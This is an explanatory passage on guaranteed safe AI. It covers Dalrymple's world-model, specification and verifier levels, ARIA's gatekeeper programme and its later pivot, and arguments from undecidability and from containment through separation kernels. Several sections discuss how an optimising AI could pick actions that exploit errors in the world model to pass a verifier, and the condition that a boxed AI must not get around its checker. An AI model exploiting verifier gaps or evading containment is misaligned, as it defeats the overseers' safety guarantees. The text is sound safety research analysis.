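Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
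| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow from physical laws | Formal logic that relies on neural networks for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the AI's responses |
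| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI wrote and people audited | Automated attacks that also use the AI's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
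| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, since a simple program can check it. Designers can also mix levels within one system, for instance by describing its sensors rigorously and the people around it only roughly.

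A separation theorem comes close to level 5 in the first column, at least for everything outside the machine. It limits what crosses the boundary without assuming anything about who or what is on the other side. This makes the guarantee robust, but it also means the theorem can't guarantee against harm, because almost any message would cause a disaster in some possible world.

Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller. For an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect to need machine learning, and they warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Among other options, they suggest having language models write the world model as a readable program that experts can inspect.

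### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described how the components could fit together in a "gatekeeper". He wrote it as the plan for a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The workflow has five steps:

1. Experts write the world model and the specification with the help of AI assistants, and people audit every change.
2. A powerful AI model learns to control some system, such as an electricity grid, in a way that is easy to verify.
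3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A small, formally verified program checks the proof.
5. The operators deploy the controller only if the proof is valid.

The proof must show that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most some limit p. An ordinary evaluation estimates how often a model misbehaves on a finite list of questions, but users may ask questions that aren't on it.

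Dalrymple's workflow checks the whole controller before deployment. The general framework allows a verifier to check the AI's output instead, so a gatekeeper could approve one action at a time and block any action that lacks a proof or a low enough bound.

Dalrymple gave a sample specification, which in words is

P(someone suffers harm if the AI acts, but would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

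Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing avoids blaming it for accidents it had no part in. But the comparison can also miss real failures. Suppose a hospital would lose power if the grid controller did nothing. If the controller acts so badly that the hospital loses power anyway, the harm to patients doesn't count, because they would have suffered in either case.

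The specification also treats one injury and a catastrophe alike. A controller with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone in a city would pass. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a better approach, a "societal risk curve", which sets a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. They think society should choose those limits, ideally by collective deliberation.

Harmful advice is much harder to specify than a power cut. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it, so a proof would need a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a neural network's beliefs.

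They are more confident about narrow tasks, such as building a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. This requirement is much more modest than the proof of safety that Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for a year earlier, and a machine that met it could still do useful work.

### What isolation still has to do

Dalrymple and colleagues say that their approach does not depend on whether the AI is contained. The guarantee holds if the verifier and the world model establish that the AI is safe.

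That is true by definition, but only because the definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety. Suppose the proof for a grid controller covers only its commands to power stations. If the controller can also send messages to other computers, the proof doesn't cover those messages. The designers can either add every such channel to the world model or close it. A separation kernel closes many of them, leaving far less of the world to model.

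Isolation also matters before there is a proof. In Dalrymple's workflow, the AI assistants that help write the specification must stay at roughly human level, but the controller may be strongly superhuman. The controller has to exist before anyone can prove anything about it, so the finished guarantee can't make its training safe, and something else has to contain it until the proof is finished.

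Dalrymple and colleagues do describe a kind of isolation for the AI that searches for proofs. This AI would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world and have no way to act on it.

### One in a million, if the model is right

Suppose a verifier proves that an action causes harm with probability at most one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong. If it is wrong, the proof gives no protection, and for all anyone has proved, harm could be certain. The overall guarantee is therefore

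P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%.

Improving the proof from one in a million to one in a billion leaves the total at about 1%, while halving the chance that the model is wrong roughly halves the total. Once the proof is reasonably strong, almost all further progress has to come from improving the model.

The 1% is a worst case. If a wrong model led to harm only one time in a thousand, the total risk would fall to about 11 in a million. But the one-in-a-thousand rate has to come from outside the proof, for example from tests or from a second safeguard that doesn't rely on the same model.

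Repeated actions raise the risk. If the model is right about all actions or wrong about all of them, 10,000 such actions bring the total risk to about 2%. If the model can instead go wrong at any step, the guarantee weakens much faster. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this case. If the chance of error is at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, the guaranteed probability falls below one half after 69 steps. To keep it at 99% for a million steps, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million.

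These calculations also assume that the AI doesn't seek out the model's mistakes. Suppose the model is right about 99% of possible actions and underestimates the danger of the rest. A randomly chosen action would rarely be one the model misjudges. But an AI that searches for the most profitable action the verifier will accept may choose a misjudged one almost every time, because the model's errors let profitable but dangerous actions through. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with specifications, where a rough stand-in for "harm" may work well until a powerful optimiser targets it.

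Their main remedy is to include uncertainty in the world model. For example, the fenced drone's designers calculated its 40-metre stopping distance by assuming that it could always slow down by 5 metres per second every second. The model might instead allow for any braking rate between 3 and 5. The proof would then also cover a damaged rotor, but the drone would have to stay 67 metres from the fence. Allowing for more possibilities makes reality less likely to fall outside the model, but it also reduces the number of useful actions the verifier can approve.

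Some people object that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That doesn't seem to follow, because an AI needs to predict only what matters to its own plan and can correct mistakes as it goes, whereas a verifier has to allow for every way the plan could hurt someone.

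Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but some approaches need far fewer assumptions. For example, an operator can disconnect a machine without a theory of human biology.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification can't give strong guarantees about what AI does in the physical world. Three of his premises are directly relevant to world models. Omohundro replied in the discussion that followed.

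Dickson begins from the fact that a proof derives symbolic statements from other symbolic statements, which doesn't show that the symbols match reality. Verification suits computer programs well because they are themselves made of symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology have no comparably complete set of rules.

Omohundro disagrees about physics, citing physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the standard model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers build on physics with simpler models of fluids, materials and circuits, which they check by experiment. Researchers have begun writing some of these models in proof languages such as Lean.

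Other participants doubted that this chain from particles to engineering is so solid. One argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms that ice takes under pressure. In practice, people find the higher-level rules by experiment, then overbuild their machines to allow for what the rules miss. Another participant replied that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out and can check whether it matters.

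Even if Omohundro is right about the fundamental laws, a gatekeeper would use higher-level models rather than model individual particles, and such models can be wrong. But people already rely on them to design bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. So a proof can still be useful, even though the gap between symbols and reality limits what it can guarantee.

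Dickson next argues that we have no good models of human bodies or societies, although the threats people fear most, such as engineered viruses, act through bodies and societies. This is a more damaging objection than his point about symbols, because engineers do have good models of bridges.

Omohundro's reply is to design systems that people can verify, instead of trying to verify existing ones. In the discussion, he said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, with software that has no security holes, hardware that doesn't leak signals and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. This answers Dickson well for software and hardware, because people can redesign a computer to make a proof easier, which they can't do with the human body. Social mechanisms fall somewhere in between, since people can redesign a voting system, but it will still depend on voters they can't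 redesign.

A commenter showed how hard the problem is even without biology, using the example of proving that a program will never send a series of ordinary-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in some database server on the internet. This is much harder than proving that the program itself is secure, because the verifier would need to know every weakness of everything the program might reach, rather than understand only that program. Omohundro's plan avoids this by verifying the database instead, which works only for databases whose owners cooperate.

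In the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model can list a range of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must show that the AI is safe for every behaviour in that range. This works for a pedestrian, who can walk only so fast, but it works badly for someone who reads an AI's advice. If the model allows the reader to do anything a person could do, a disaster might follow even a simple greeting, so the verifier can't approve it. If the model excludes disastrous reactions, it assumes that persuasion will fail, when the operator wanted to find out whether it would.

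Finally, Dickson says that people can't measure the inputs to such models accurately enough. Even a perfect theory of the body would need data about the particular body. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply, so people have to infer those facts from observations and allow for uncertainty.

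Omohundro's point about design helps here too, because engineers can choose systems that tolerate rough measurements. If the drone's distance sensor may be wrong by 2 metres, the drone can turn back at 42 metres instead of 40. In other systems, small errors grow. If an error doubles every day, a measurement accurate to one part in a million is useless after about 20 days, and one a thousand times more accurate stays useful for only about 10 days longer.

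So Dickson's argument is strongest against proofs that an AI's effects on people will be harmless, and weakest against proofs about machines that people design. It also doesn't rule out a proof about the narrow DNA machine, since a list of forbidden sequences needs no model of the body. But that proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

### What undecidability rules out

Some critics say safety proofs for advanced AI are impossible in principle. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that containing a superintelligence would require solving an undecidable problem, because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people.

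This kind of argument rests on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Given any harmless program T, one can build a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T halts. An algorithm that could always recognise harm could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The argument assumes that the algorithm must give the right answer for every program, but a gatekeeper can accept programs that come with a valid proof and refuse all the others, including many harmless ones. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that counts down from any whole number to zero provably halts, because the number gets smaller at each step.

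*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, under unusually strict definitions of these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving any problem that a human can provably solve.

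In the simplest version of the proof, a system A reports whether programs always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that runs A on G itself. G runs forever if A reports that G halts, and stops immediately if A gives any other output. If A is safe, it can't report that G halts, because the report would then be false. G therefore halts, and anyone who trusts A can work this out, but A can never report it.

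This limitation would be acceptable in a gatekeeper. It would have to refuse G, a strange program built around a copy of the gatekeeper, but refusing a harmless program does no damage. A second checker that assumed A was safe could approve G, although it would have a similar limitation. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of definite answers, and they stress that looser definitions may allow useful systems. Their definition of "safe" also has little to do with harm, since a system that gave a terrorist accurate instructions would meet it.

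Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest claim, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He defines an alignment property as a property of what a program computes, and applies Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of this kind for every program. Melo and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding this problem by allowing only finite systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita argues against their proposal using Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

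But he concedes that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, although deciding it may take far too long. This is a large concession, because operators run particular machines. Checking every state is difficult, but verifiers rarely do that. The proof of seL4 instead uses the structure of the kernel, which its developers designed with verification in mind.

Gumbau Mezquita then proves that, when an AI can rewrite itself, no algorithm can always tell from its current certificate whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep such a certificate automatically. An operator could require a new proof before allowing each change, but this would slow the AI down and block some good changes.

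A proof about a boundary avoids much of the problem. Suppose an operator wants to be sure that a program P never outputs a number of 100 or more. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every P. Suppose the operator instead puts P behind a checker that forwards numbers below 100 and drops everything else. The combined system never outputs 100 or more, whatever P is, and proving this requires no analysis of P. The proof holds even if P runs forever or rewrites itself into something far more intelligent, provided that P can't change the checker or get around it.

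A separation kernel is meant to satisfy that proviso by keeping the boundary fixed, whatever the AI changes inside its partition. Gumbau Mezquita counts boxing among developers' "mandatory structural sacrifices", so even on his account undecidability does not rule out containment.

The boundary proof works because a simple program can check whether a number is below 100. If the AI's output is a program for others to run, the checker must again handle arbitrary programs and reject any that lack a proof. If the output is advice, the checker needs a definition of harmful advice before computability becomes relevant.

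### ARIA's change of course

The research programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple originally planned to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing electricity grids or managing supply chains. He hoped this would help persuade the world to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified model of the incentives, countries and companies might agree to this if making superhuman AI safe to use freely took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime.

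In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants.

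ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications such as energy networks, although existing projects could finish. The programme had allowed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper could then have offered a safer way to use it. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false. If people can use a powerful model directly, a gatekeeper restricts only those who choose to go through it.

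Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. In May 2026, she set out new aims in *Safeguarded AI*, which kept the old title. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The £18 million went towards open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, but Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices.

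This brings the programme much closer to verified kernels. Ammann cites seL4's performance in DARPA's helicopter project as evidence that formal verification can work on real systems. Kathleen Fisher, who led that project, now runs ARIA. Dalrymple suggested that the first demonstration be a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

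By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The programme is due to end in 2027. Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. She also lists as an open question whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, because how much AI agents can help depends partly on how aligned and reliable they are.
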